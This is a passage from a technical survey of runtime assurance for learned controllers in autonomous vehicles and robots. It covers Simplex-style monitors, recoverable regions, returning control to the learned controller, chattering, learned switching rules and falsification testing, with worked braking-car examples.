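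The methods above all need a backup that engineers can analyse in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. Their monitor stores a sequence of commands that would keep the system safe from its present state. It replaces the sequence only with another that it has checked. Each cycle has five steps:

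1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence that starts with that command and continues with commands of its own.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the model includes disturbances, it computes reachable sets instead.
4. If the sequence is *permanently safe*, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.
5. The actuators carry out the first command in the stored sequence, and the monitor removes that command from the list.

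A sequence of commands is permanently safe if it keeps the system within its limits and repeating the last command forever would keep it there. For a car approaching a wall, the network might propose holding the speed for one period, and the backup would then add full braking. The monitor accepts the sequence if the car would still stop in time.

If the backup proposes no safe sequence, the car executes the remaining braking commands from the last accepted sequence. It does the same if a controller crashes or the check takes too long. When only one command is left, the system repeats it. The learned controller regains control as soon as a new sequence passes the check.

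A faulty backup can therefore reduce performance but cannot make the system unsafe. The proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence, and the monitor only replaces it with another permanently safe one. The proof holds only if the monitor is correct and the model covers how the real vehicle moves.

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers choose their commands by numerical optimisation, which does not guarantee safe commands. In a run with seven robots, the backup proposed paths that crossed at the eleventh step. The monitor rejected them, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. In a harder run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

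The check was also fast enough when the model included uncertainty. For seven robots, a laptop computed the reachable sets in about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances, well within the 300-millisecond control step.

The second case study used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The backup was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft respond to the warning about its closest neighbour. They compared the networks on their own against Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

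| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, Black-Box Simplex and the networks alone were both safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a manoeuvre similar to a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

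These flights had no wind or model error, and the 15-aircraft run met its limit by only half a foot. A real system would need a margin for wind and model error. Computing time is also a constraint, because the monitor had only two seconds between decisions. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor could simulate only about seven seconds ahead for 15 aircraft in that interval. A real system would need faster code or several processors.

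### States that do not belong in the region

A finite simulation can miss a crash that happens just after it ends. For example, a monitor that simulates a car's motion for three seconds will not detect a collision with a wall in the fourth. The simulation has to end with the system in a condition that stays safe, such as with the car parked, the drone landed or the state inside a certified ellipsoid.

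That final condition is easy to get wrong. In the robot study, Mehmood and colleagues accept a sequence if the robots stay far enough apart throughout and their final straight-line paths never cross. But robots whose paths don't cross can still come too close. For example, if one robot overtakes another on a parallel line one unit away, they violate the 1.7-unit minimum separation. The test allows this failure, although it did not occur in the reported runs.

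The condition for the F-16s is better. It requires the distance between every pair of aircraft to have been growing for several seconds, with their wings nearly level. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the distance between them will keep growing once it has started to grow.

Momentum creates a similar problem for SOTER, the drone framework whose theorem requires the backup to keep the system in *φ*_safe from every state in *φ*_safe. This condition fails if an engineer defines *φ*_safe by position alone. Suppose the set contains every position outside a building, at any speed. It then includes a drone one metre from the wall, flying towards it at 5 metres per second. If the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop.

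A wider margin around the building does not help, because a drone just outside the margin and moving towards it will still cross into it before it can stop. SOTER's two-period look-ahead does not help either. If the monitor runs every 150 milliseconds, a drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second can fly at most 1.5 metres in two periods, so the backup may take over only 1.5 metres from the wall. Even if the backup braked immediately, the drone would hit the wall at about 3 metres per second.

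The recoverable set has to account for speed as well as position, as the stopping-distance formula for the braking car does. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines a recoverable set that allows for the system's inertia.

Moving obstacles require still more information, including their speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second stops in 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. A vehicle approaching at 10 metres per second covers another 25 metres in that time, so the car needs a gap of at least 50 metres to stop before they collide, and it is then still in the other vehicle's way.

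In the distributed design, the recoverable set covers pairs of robots, and each backup does half the work of keeping a pair apart. The proof relies on every robot following this rule. For its flock of robots, the design also assumes that each robot accurately senses its neighbours' positions and speeds. Neither assumption is realistic for a pedestrian or a human driver.

Actuator limits matter most for systems that are unstable without constant correction. If the cart under an inverted pendulum can accelerate at only 2 metres per second squared, it cannot recover a pole that is at rest and leaning more than about 12 degrees from vertical. A calculation that ignored the motor's limit could wrongly classify much larger angles as recoverable.

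The region also changes with load and friction. If extra cargo raises a vehicle's mass by a quarter, the same braking force produces a fifth less deceleration, and the vehicle needs 25% more distance to stop. A region computed for the empty vehicle would include states from which the loaded one cannot recover.

### When a part breaks

A physical fault can cause the same kind of change suddenly. If a wheel on the pendulum's cart is damaged, friction rises, and an ellipsoid computed for the undamaged cart may no longer be valid. Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex to handle such faults as well as errors in the learned controller's software.

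RSimplex adds a monitor that compares the system's actual motion with the motion its model predicts from the commands. A large difference suggests a physical fault. The monitor filters out rapid fluctuations in this difference. The backup takes over if the filtered difference exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the recoverable region.

The backup uses a similar estimate to cancel much of the fault's effect. Wang and colleagues prove that the real system then stays within a distance *ε* of the path a fault-free system would follow. They shrink the original ellipsoid by *ε* and use the smaller one for switching. After a switch, the system may briefly leave the smaller ellipsoid but cannot leave the original.

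The designer has to know in advance how large the faults could be. Allowing for larger faults increases *ε*, and if *ε* is too large, the smaller ellipsoid disappears. The proof also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, which excludes many of the faults that worry engineers most, such as a jammed rudder.

In simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, the researchers introduced a fault in 5,000 runs with different starting states and fault times. The monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. The monitor missed another fault, which tripled the size of a disturbance and raised its frequency from 2.5 to 150 hertz, because the filter removed most of the signal. The switching rule based on the ellipsoid still protects the system in such a case, but it reacts only when the system reaches the ellipsoid's edge.

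The fault monitor measures only how the aircraft responds to commands, not whether the commands are sensible, so it does not detect software errors. The learned controller began sending random commands at 0.25 seconds, and the backup took over at 0.56 seconds, once the aircraft had reached the edge of the smaller ellipsoid. The backup then kept the aircraft safe through two physical faults.

### Rebuilding the region for the path ahead

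A safe region that has to hold under every possible condition may be very small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues) instead rebuilds the region as conditions change. In its example, a delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, and the condition that changes is how sharply the path bends.

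Before the robot runs, the researchers find a small ellipsoid that is valid for every bend. They then divide the possible bends into narrow ranges and the robot's possible states into cells. A cell counts as recoverable for one range of bends if a reachability calculation shows that the backup will bring the robot into the ellipsoid without letting it stray more than 1 metre from the path. If a cell fails, the program divides it and tries again. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup.

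While the robot runs, the monitor estimates which bends lie ahead and keeps only the cells that are recoverable for all of them. It predicts where the learned controller's command would take the robot and switches to a backup if that state lies outside the remaining cells. The robot has two backups, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. The monitor can start a recovery with the slower one and then change to the faster one.

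Keeping the cells that the two regions share does not guarantee recovery, because each region is calculated on the assumption that the bend stays within one range during the whole recovery. A robot might start in a state that is recoverable on both left and right bends, then follow a left bend into a state that is no longer recoverable when the path turns right.

With the learned controller's steering reversed, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres in 4,000 simulated runs along randomly bending paths. These runs used the same simple equations as the region calculations, and the monitor looked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead.

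The result did not hold under more realistic conditions. In a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres with the same look-ahead. The physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The simple equations assume that the robot can change its speed and turning rate instantly, so the computed region has the same kind of error as a safe set that ignores momentum.

Jäger and colleagues compensated by lengthening the look-ahead. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the physical robot stayed within its limit when it had either backup alone, but exceeded it three times in 43 interventions when it could use both. With 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.7 metres throughout 70 interventions. These tests support the longer look-ahead for this robot, but the researchers chose it by trial, so the original proof does not cover it.

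The monitor also has to estimate the bend from a stretch of path. A longer stretch smooths out noise but can hide a sharp turn. The ideal simulations used a short stretch, but the robot used a much longer one, which increases the risk of choosing a region for the wrong bend.

Over 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, the checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. Finally, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot around an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the backups intervened about once per run, not counting activations at the start and finish, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail in regular use.

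## Handing control back: chattering, needless switches and learned switching rules

A backup controller often makes the vehicle safe again within seconds, and the monitor then needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. The earliest Simplex designs had no such rule. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that those designs disabled the learned controller after one dangerous command and kept it off until a person re-enabled it.

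A system that switches only once can't chatter, but after it switches to the backup, it performs worse for the rest of the mission. Desai and colleagues measured this loss on a simulated drone protected by their SOTER framework. An off-the-shelf autopilot flew a short route in 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. The backup alone took 24 seconds. A system that could switch in both directions took 14, so returning control recovered most of the lost time. It also makes a needless switch much less harmful, because a false alarm adds a few seconds instead of slowing the rest of the mission.

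### What SOTER guarantees after a return

SOTER's conditions P2b and P3 ensure that the learned controller regains control and does not lose it again immediately. But they guarantee it only one decision period of control.

When the learned controller regains control in the return set, *φ*_safer, it has 2Δ of safe time. It may have used up half of that by the next check, in which case the monitor has to switch again. A system can alternate forever, running the learned controller for one period and the backup for a few, and still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

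The gap between the two thresholds determines how likely chattering is, and in the drone study there is no gap. Desai and colleagues set *φ*_safer to contain every state in *φ*_safe from which no commands could take the drone out of *φ*_safe within 2Δ, and the forward switch happens when some commands could. Every state in *φ*_safe therefore meets the condition for either a forward switch or a return, so a drone that drifts back and forth across the boundary of *φ*_safer changes controllers each time a check finds it on the other side.

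Desai and colleagues chose this set to maximise performance. They warn that a small gap can increase switching, and they leave the choice of gap to the programmer. For the drone's battery, they chose a very wide gap, and the learned controller regains control only once the charge is above 85%.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backups took over 109 times, and the learned controllers were active more than 96% of the time. About one takeover per hour is not chattering, so a zero-width band doesn't always cause chattering. Whether it occurs also depends on how the learned controller behaves near the threshold.

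### A braking car that chatters

In the braking car example, the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the one-period threshold is 36.0 metres from the wall, which allows for the possibility that the network accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the next check.

Suppose the monitor uses this threshold both to switch to the backup and to switch back, and the network is already braking at 5.5 metres per second squared, compared with the backup's 6. With the network alone braking from 36.0 metres, the car would still hit the wall at about 2 metres per second, so it needs the backup.

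Let the margin be the gap to the wall minus the threshold for the car's current speed. Two calculations explain what happens to it:

- Under the backup, the margin grows by 8 centimetres per period. The threshold includes an allowance for acceleration, and this allowance shrinks as the car slows down.
- Under the network, the margin shrinks by 9 centimetres per period at 20 metres per second, because the network brakes more weakly than the backup.

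Each controller therefore undoes the other's work in about one period. If the car starts exactly at the threshold with the network in charge, the controllers take turns in this order, where N is one period under the network and B is one under the backup:

N B B N B N N B N B N N B N N B

Control switches 12 times in 1.6 seconds. The chattering ends when the car has slowed to about 11 metres per second, because weak braking reduces the margin less at lower speeds. The network then keeps control until the car stops.

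The car stops 0.6 metres from the wall, so the safety proof holds throughout. The harm to the brakes and passengers is slight in this example because the braking only varies between 5.5 and 6.

Rapid chattering is most likely when the network behaves almost as cautiously as the backup, which is also when switching helps least. A worse network that held its speed instead of braking would chatter less, because the car would lose 2 metres of margin in a single period and the backup would need about 25 periods to regain them.

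### What a hysteresis band costs

The table shows how the same car behaves from the same starting point with a hysteresis band or with a minimum stay, which keeps the backup in control for a set time. The band's width is the margin the car must regain before the network takes over again.

| Return rule | Changes of control | Time under the backup | Distance from the wall at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
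| Same threshold in both directions | 12 | 0.7 s | 0.6 m |
| Band of 0.5 m | 2 | 0.8 s | 0.9 m |
| Band of 2 m | 2 | 2.7 s | 2.4 m |
| Band of 3 m | 1 | From the forward switch onwards | 2.5 m |
| Minimum stay of 0.5 s | 4 | 1.0 s | 1.0 m |

A half-metre band removes the chattering with almost no downside. With a 2-metre band, the backup does nearly all of the braking, and the network regains control only once the car has slowed to about 3 metres per second.

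A band of 3 metres leaves the car stuck, which violates P2b. The backup stops the car 2.5 metres from the wall and can only brake, so the margin never reaches 3 metres. A designer who wants a wide band needs a backup that can move the vehicle away from danger, or a person who can release it.

A minimum stay is safe only for the backup, because the monitor must always be able to make a forward switch. Suppose the designer also made the network keep control for at least half a second after each return. At the first return in the sequence above, the car is 30.3 metres from the wall and moving at 18.25 metres per second. If the network accelerated for that half second, the car would hit the wall at 10.9 metres per second even if the backup then braked fully.

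### Return rules that look ahead

Phan and colleagues designed two return rules to prevent chattering. One is a distance margin, which they tested on a simulated rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and must stay 0.2 metres from every obstacle. At top speed, the backup controller takes over if the network's next command would bring the nearest sensor reading below 0.41 metres. Control returns to the network only when every reading is at least 0.81 metres.

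At top speed, the rover needs five control steps of 0.1 seconds to cover the 0.4 metres between these thresholds, so the forward switching condition cannot hold for the next four steps, whatever the network does. The backup can also make room after stopping by picking a safe direction at random, turning and driving until it has enough distance.

The paper's general formula for this rule needs correcting before use. It takes the distance to the farthest state that would trigger a forward switch, but according to the accompanying text and the safety argument, it should take the distance to the nearest such state.

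Under the other rule, the monitor simulates what would happen if the network took over now, and returns control to it only if no forward switch would occur in the next 10 steps. Phan and colleagues point out that this rule is less cautious than SOTER's, which has to allow for every possible command.

The prediction may be wrong, for example because an obstacle moves. The forward check still runs at every step, so an unwise return leads to another switch rather than a crash. Phan and colleagues therefore say that the return rule does not affect safety, as long as it never returns control where the forward condition holds. They also found that the exact margin or number of steps made little difference to behaviour, though they do not report how often control switched between the controllers.

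They report that the network triggered a forward switch in 456 of 10,000 runs, and that in those runs the backup drove for about 16 seconds on average. The network's own test runs lasted about 14 seconds on average, so runs with an intervention took much longer than normal ones.

### Retraining the network while the backup drives

A return rule cannot stop the network from repeating the command that caused the forward switch, so Phan and colleagues retrain the network while the backup controls the rover. The network keeps proposing commands, and a program simulates one step of each without sending it to the rover. A command that would trigger the forward switch receives a reward of −20,000, and one that would reach the target receives 10,000. All other commands receive a penalty based on the rover's distance from the target. The training algorithm then uses these rewards to adjust the network.

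To measure the effect, the researchers ran the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points. They ended a run as soon as the network proposed a command that would have triggered the switch.

| Network | Runs ending in a dangerous command | Runs reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
| After about 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 |
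| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training | 78 | 879 |

Retraining worked better than ordinary training because it concentrated on states near the switching threshold, where the network's mistakes were. But the obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing, so these figures do not show how far the improvement carries over to a new obstacle layout. A rate of 8 dangerous runs in 1,000 is still far too high to remove the backup controller.

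The researchers repeated the experiment on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the controller cannot remove insulin once it is delivered, so the backup turns off the pump. They deliberately undertrained the network. It triggered forward switches in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

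Retraining weakens any evidence about performance, since the network that regains control is no longer the one that engineers tested. The safety argument is as strong as before, because the forward check never relied on the network's behaviour.

### When a network learns to rely on its backup

Engineers may want the backup active during training too, especially if the network trains on a real vehicle. Phan and colleagues found that training this way can produce a network that is unsafe without its backup. They trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, in which a network tries actions and learns from the rewards they earn.

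They compared two ways of handling a command from which the backup could not recover:

- **Replacement.** The backup's command replaces the network's, the run continues, and the algorithm learns from the backup's command.
- **Penalty.** The algorithm learns from the network's own command, with a penalty attached. The backup then ends the run safely, and the algorithm learns nothing from the backup's commands.

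After a million training steps, the researchers tested each network from 1,000 starting points without a backup. The networks trained with replacement issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties issued none, and every run lasted the full 500 steps. Replacing dangerous commands with randomly chosen safe ones instead of the backup's also led to failures in all 1,000 runs.

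This is probably because the algorithm never records a bad outcome for a dangerous command that has been replaced, so training does not steer the network away from that command.

This result comes from one simple system, and the comparison changed two things at once, because the penalty method both punished the dangerous command and left out the backup's command. The experiment did not test penalising the network while letting the run continue under the backup, which might also work.

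Dependence on the backup matters even if the backup will always be available. A network that keeps driving the system towards the threshold causes frequent forward switches, and at each one a delay or an error in the recoverable region could cause a crash. Engineers can detect this dependence by testing the network with the backup disconnected, as Phan and colleagues did.

### Planning the return in city traffic

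A fixed margin works for a rover among stationary obstacles, but in city traffic the right moment to return control depends on the road ahead. In *Dynamic Simplex* (2023), Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues treat the return as a planning problem. They tested their system in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a camera-based neural network as the learned controller and the simulator's autopilot as the backup.

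For a forward switch, the system estimates each controller's speed and collision risk from the current conditions and chooses the one with the better score, which takes very little time. For a return, it simulates 500 possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with changes in weather and traffic and possible sensor failures, and chooses the option with the best expected result. This took 0.94 seconds on average, which is acceptable because the backup drives in the meantime.

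The score for a return includes a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far. Luo and colleagues leave this penalty out of the forward decision because it might delay an urgent switch. They also prohibit returns at intersections and roundabouts and during lane changes.

They compared five systems on four tracks, with 30 runs per track. In some tests, something covered the centre camera partway through the run and stayed there. Adding up the results across the tracks gives these totals:

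| System | Unfinished runs out of 120, cameras working | Unfinished runs out of 120, centre camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 32 | 72 |
| Backup alone | 30 | 30 |
| Forward switch only | 31 | 31 |
| Both switches, judged on current conditions | 3 | 33 |
| Both switches, with a planned return | 1 | 6 |

Planning mattered most when the camera failed. The system that used only current conditions to decide when to hand control back left 33 runs unfinished, compared with 6 for the system that planned ahead. Planning also reduced switching when the cameras worked, from 1.5–4.7 returns per run to 0.7–3.0, depending on the track. With the camera covered, however, planning led to slightly more returns on two of the four tracks.

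The system also saved time. On the motorway track, the median journey took 362 seconds with a planned return, 427 with the simpler return rule and 565 with only a forward switch. The network alone took 291 seconds, but it often caused collisions.

All 30 of the backup's unfinished runs in the table were on the same suburban track, which it never completed. The system with only a forward switch also failed there every time, because it could not return control to a network that completed the track in 29 of 30 runs. Returning control made up for a poor backup in this study, but the Simplex safety argument requires a backup that engineers have verified.

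Increasing the number of simulated futures from 500 to 2,000 reduced the average number of switches further, from 5.4 to 3.3, but each decision took 3 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. Luo and colleagues restart the calculation if conditions change while it is running.

They acknowledge that their data-driven method is not verifiable. Even the forward switch relied on a neural network's estimate of collision risk in these experiments. They suggest adding a verified check to that switch, which a real vehicle would need.

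### Enlarging the region to avoid needless switches

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reduces needless switches by enlarging the known recoverable region while the system runs.

Their monitor starts with a small region it has proved safe. If the network's command would lead outside it, the monitor computes where the backup would take the system from there. If the backup would stay safe and return to the region, or stay safe forever in some other way, the monitor adds the new states to the region and allows the command. It stores the result, so it does not have to repeat the proof on the next lap or cycle.

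If the proof fails, the program can try to repair the backup. In a small example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the known region runs from −1 to 4. The network's command would move *x* to 6. From there, the backup would let *x* continue to rise past 8, so the monitor cannot add that state to the region. The program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region and finds "down, down". It adds this sequence to the backup, which extends the region to 6. Another repair extends it to 8, the upper safety limit.

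The researchers tested the method on a simulated racing car, whose backup controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. In one test of 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, they varied how many neighbouring states the monitor tried to add at once. With the smallest setting, the monitor enlarged the region 2,945 times, and the backup intervened in 123 cycles. With the largest, the monitor enlarged the region only 803 times, but the backup intervened 268 times because proofs about larger groups of states failed more often.

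Each check took about 10 milliseconds and each enlargement less than a second. A racing car cannot wait that long for a command, so Maderbacher and colleagues suggest letting the backup drive while the proof runs or doing the proofs in advance. Repairing the backup took 18 hours for ten laps of the Silverstone track. The model also lets the car's speed change instantly, so the computed region ignores momentum and would not be safe for a real car.

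Enlarging the region does not prevent chattering, because the monitor chooses between the two commands afresh in every cycle and has no separate rule for returning control to the network. In another test, the network controlled the flow of water into two connected tanks, and its commands always aimed to fill them. The monitor first enlarged the region to allow higher water levels. Once the tanks were nearly full, it switched rapidly between the network, which kept the inlet open, and the backup, which closed it. These switches were now needed to keep the tanks from overflowing. A hysteresis band could have reduced their number, but the tanks would have held less water.

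### Learning when to switch

Reinforcement learning can also produce the switching rule. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that common hand-designed rules either switch too late or are too cautious. Even a rule that switches at the edge of the recoverable region may take control from a network that would have stayed safe, for example by steering around an obstacle too close for a braking backup to stop in time.

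In their method, an algorithm chooses a controller at each step and receives rewards, for example for each step the network is in control. They alter the rewards so that unsafe behaviour makes the total negative. They prove that if the best switching rule under the altered rewards earns a total of zero or more, it is safe, and no other safe rule earns more under the original rewards. In simulations where aircraft had to follow a leader and avoid obstacles, the learned rules significantly increased the network's time in control in most scenarios.

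The proof depends on how much a late crash counts in the altered rewards. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Suppose each step under the network earns 1 point, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. A run can then earn at most 100 points. A crash at step 1,000 counts about 23,000 times less than an immediate one, so the penalty would have to exceed about 2.3 million points to make that run's total negative. With a smaller penalty, the best-scoring rule could still lead to a crash.

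Engineers also have to know the rule's true total. A training algorithm estimates it from runs of limited length, which can't show a crash that would happen after they end.

The basic model is also limited to one starting state, and choosing a controller in any state leads to exactly one next state. The guarantee therefore covers a single run with a network whose behaviour never changes. Miller and colleagues say that their method extends to other kinds of model. But a rule that relies on the network to steer around an obstacle is safe only while the network still does so. If engineers retrain the network, they have to show again that the rule is safe, which gives up one of the main attractions of Simplex.

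Learned rules of this type can also chatter. Miller and colleagues prove that at least one of the best safe rules depends only on the system's current state. If that state describes only the vehicle, the rule makes the same choice at a given position and speed whichever controller is in charge, so it cannot have a hysteresis band. A designer who wants one has to include the current controller in the state and penalize switching, as Luo and colleagues did.

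It is safer to keep a verified forward check and let the learned rule only switch to the backup earlier than the check requires or delay a return that the check would allow. SOTER's safety proof still holds, because the learned controller never keeps or regains control in a state that the original rule would have ruled out. A bad learned rule can then do no worse than leave the backup in charge for too long. However, the designer gives up the extra freedom that Miller and colleagues are looking for, because the learned controller is not allowed to enter a state from which only it could recover.

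## Automated search for switching failures

A tester can break a proof's assumptions one at a time, but a real crash may result from several small problems at once, such as a slightly low speed reading, slow brakes and an unlucky starting distance. There are too many combinations for a person to try, so engineers use programs to search for the ones that cause a crash, a method called *falsification*.

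Researchers have built many falsification tools, but most published searches test a learned controller or a backup controller on its own. Testing the switch between them requires different scores and conditions.

### How falsification works

A falsification tool needs a simulator, a list of conditions to vary, a score that measures how close each run came to failure, and an optimiser that tries to lower the score. It repeats three steps:

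1. The optimiser picks a value for each condition, such as the starting distance or the amount of rain.
2. The simulator runs the system under those conditions.
3. The tool calculates the score, and the optimiser uses it to pick the next values.

The search ends when a run breaks the requirement or when the tool has used up its budget of simulations.

The score is usually calculated from the requirement. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The score, or *robustness*, is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. A run that peaks at 90 scores 30, and one that peaks at 115 scores 5. Neither run fails, but the second gives the optimiser a better place to continue from. A negative score means the run broke the requirement.

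This guidance can make a large difference. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest falsification results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. One task was to break this speed limit in a model of a car with an automatic gearbox. Random throttle and brake inputs never broke it in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. CRLFal, a tool that uses reinforcement learning, broke it in all ten trials and needed about 31 simulations on average. Random inputs were enough on easier tasks, such as breaking a limit on engine speed, which took about eight simulations.

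A search that finds a failure gives engineers a run they can repeat and study. This is much stronger evidence than finding no failures, because a tool that finds none may have searched in the wrong places.

### Scores aimed at the switch

A tester could score the braking car by its distance from the wall when it stops. That score would reveal a crash but not whether the monitor, the backup or the brakes caused it. Three other scores measure the handover directly:

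- **Recovery margin** is the distance to the edge of the recoverable region at the moment the backup's first command takes effect. For a car with a gap *g* to the wall, a speed *v* and full braking *b*, it is *g* − *v*²/(2*b*). If it is negative, the backup can no longer prevent a crash.
- **Lateness** is the time between the last recoverable moment and the moment the backup's first command takes effect.
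- **Switch count** is the largest number of changes of control in any window of a set length, such as one second.

The recovery margin is usually the best measure for guiding a search. Lateness is zero whenever the backup takes over in time, so it cannot distinguish a near miss from a comfortable handover. Using the margin also shortens each simulation, because the tool can calculate it at the handover without simulating the crash. Lateness is more useful after the search, when engineers want to know how much sooner the backup must take over.

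A positive recovery margin shows how much of the threshold's safety margin is left. For the car at 20 metres per second, the safety margin is 2.7 metres.

The tester should calculate the score by simulating the backup from the handover state, using the most accurate simulator available, and checking whether the system recovers. If the tester used the monitor's own map of the recoverable region instead, a state wrongly included in the map would pass both the monitor and the test.

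A search for chattering needs to count switches because the other scores can miss it. The chattering car in the earlier example changed controllers seven times in its first second but still stopped safely. Because the count is a whole number, many different runs get the same score, which makes it harder to guide the search. A tester can break these ties by adding a small term for how close the system came to one more switch.

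The competition's gearbox model has a similar requirement that the car stay in each gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With a fixed input format, choosing inputs at random produced a violation for each of the four gears in all ten trials, and the average number of simulations needed ranged from under 2 to 74 across the gears. A tester could write the same requirement for a Simplex system, with controllers in place of gears. The requirement should be used only to test for chattering, because a monitor that forced the network to stay in control for 2.5 seconds would be dangerous.

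Some tools accept custom scores. ATheNA, a tool in the 2026 competition, combines the automatic score with one that an engineer writes. For a diving F-16, the engineer's score directs the search towards steep dives and large roll angles.

### What to vary

The search should start the system near the switching threshold, where a small change in distance or speed can determine whether the monitor switches now or at the next check. It should also vary the sensor errors and the delay before the backup's command takes effect. The ranges for both need to come from measurements of the real hardware, because a search that allows an unrealistic delay, such as ten seconds for a brake, will find crashes that aren't useful to engineers.

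Testers must choose between two kinds of test for the learned controller's commands. The first keeps the real network in place and varies the conditions it encounters, such as the weather. This finds failures that the network could actually cause, but the results may no longer hold after the network is retrained.

In the second, the tester removes the network and lets the optimiser choose the commands. Proofs such as SOTER's cover any command within the permitted limits, so any failure under such commands comes from the monitor, the backup or an assumption. The result also remains valid when engineers retrain the network.

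Searching over commands can take many simulations. For a ten-second run with a new command every tenth of a second, the search must choose 100 values. Tools reduce this number by holding each command for longer, and the competition's fixed format for the gearbox model lets the inputs jump at most once every five seconds. A search with such infrequent changes could miss a switching failure. Yang and colleagues designed their monitor on the assumption that each command stays constant until the next check, so a test of that assumption must let the command change between checks.

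### A search on the braking car

In this example, the car starts at 20 metres per second and the monitor uses the one-period threshold, which is 36.0 metres at that speed. The backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The search varies four conditions:

- The starting gap is between 36 and 39 metres.
- The network's acceleration is between −2 and 2 metres per second squared and stays constant until the brakes act.
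- The speed reading is wrong by up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction.
- The brakes act up to 0.1 seconds after the monitor switches.

If the speed reading is exact and the brakes act immediately, no combination of starting gap and acceleration gives a negative recovery margin. The worst run starts just above the threshold and accelerates fully, and its margin is almost zero. This agrees with the proof.

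When all four conditions can vary, a simple optimiser finds a crash on its fifth run. It tries both ends of the range for acceleration, then for delay, then for the speed error, each time keeping the value that gives the lowest margin. It then changes the starting gap in half-metre steps, and the search ends after 11 runs. The table shows the first run, each improvement and the run that ended the search.

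| Starting gap | Acceleration | Speed error | Brake delay | Recovery margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.0 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 0.05 s | 1.67 m |
| 38.0 m | 2 m/s² | 0 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.64 m |
| 38.0 m | 2 m/s² | 0 m/s | 0.10 s | −0.72 m |
| 38.0 m | 2 m/s² | −0.5 m/s | 0.10 s | −3.45 m |
| 37.5 m | 2 m/s² | −0.5 m/s | 0.10 s | −3.95 m |
| 37.0 m | 2 m/s² | −0.5 m/s | 0.10 s | −4.45 m |
| 36.5 m | 2 m/s² | −0.5 m/s | 0.10 s | −2.22 m |

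In the worst run, which starts at 37.0 metres, the car hits the wall at 7.3 metres per second. The backup could have prevented the crash by braking within the first 0.14 seconds, but the brakes act at 0.3 seconds, which is 0.16 seconds too late.

In the last row, the car starts closer to the wall but does better. When it starts from 37.0 metres, it passes the check at 0.1 seconds by less than a centimetre, so the monitor does not switch until 0.2 seconds. When it starts a centimetre closer, it fails that check and brakes a tenth of a second sooner, which improves the margin from −4.45 to −1.73 metres.

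The search score often jumps near a switching threshold, so an optimiser designed for smooth scores can miss the worst case. A search should therefore restart from several places and sample densely around the threshold.

Engineers should also repeat the search after a repair. If they adopt SOTER's two-period threshold, which allows for the brake delay, the search can still find a run with a margin of −1.8 metres because the speed reading is too low. If the monitor also adds 0.5 metres per second to every reading, no run that starts at least 36.02 metres from the wall has a negative margin. A car that starts at 36.0 metres can still have about a centimetre less than the distance it needs to brake, because the brakes may act a tenth of a second late even if the monitor switches at once.

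### Finding the defect by replay

When a run fails, engineers can find out which part to repair by repeating it with one thing changed. They keep the wind, the traffic and the network's commands the same, at least until the handover, because new random values could also change the result.

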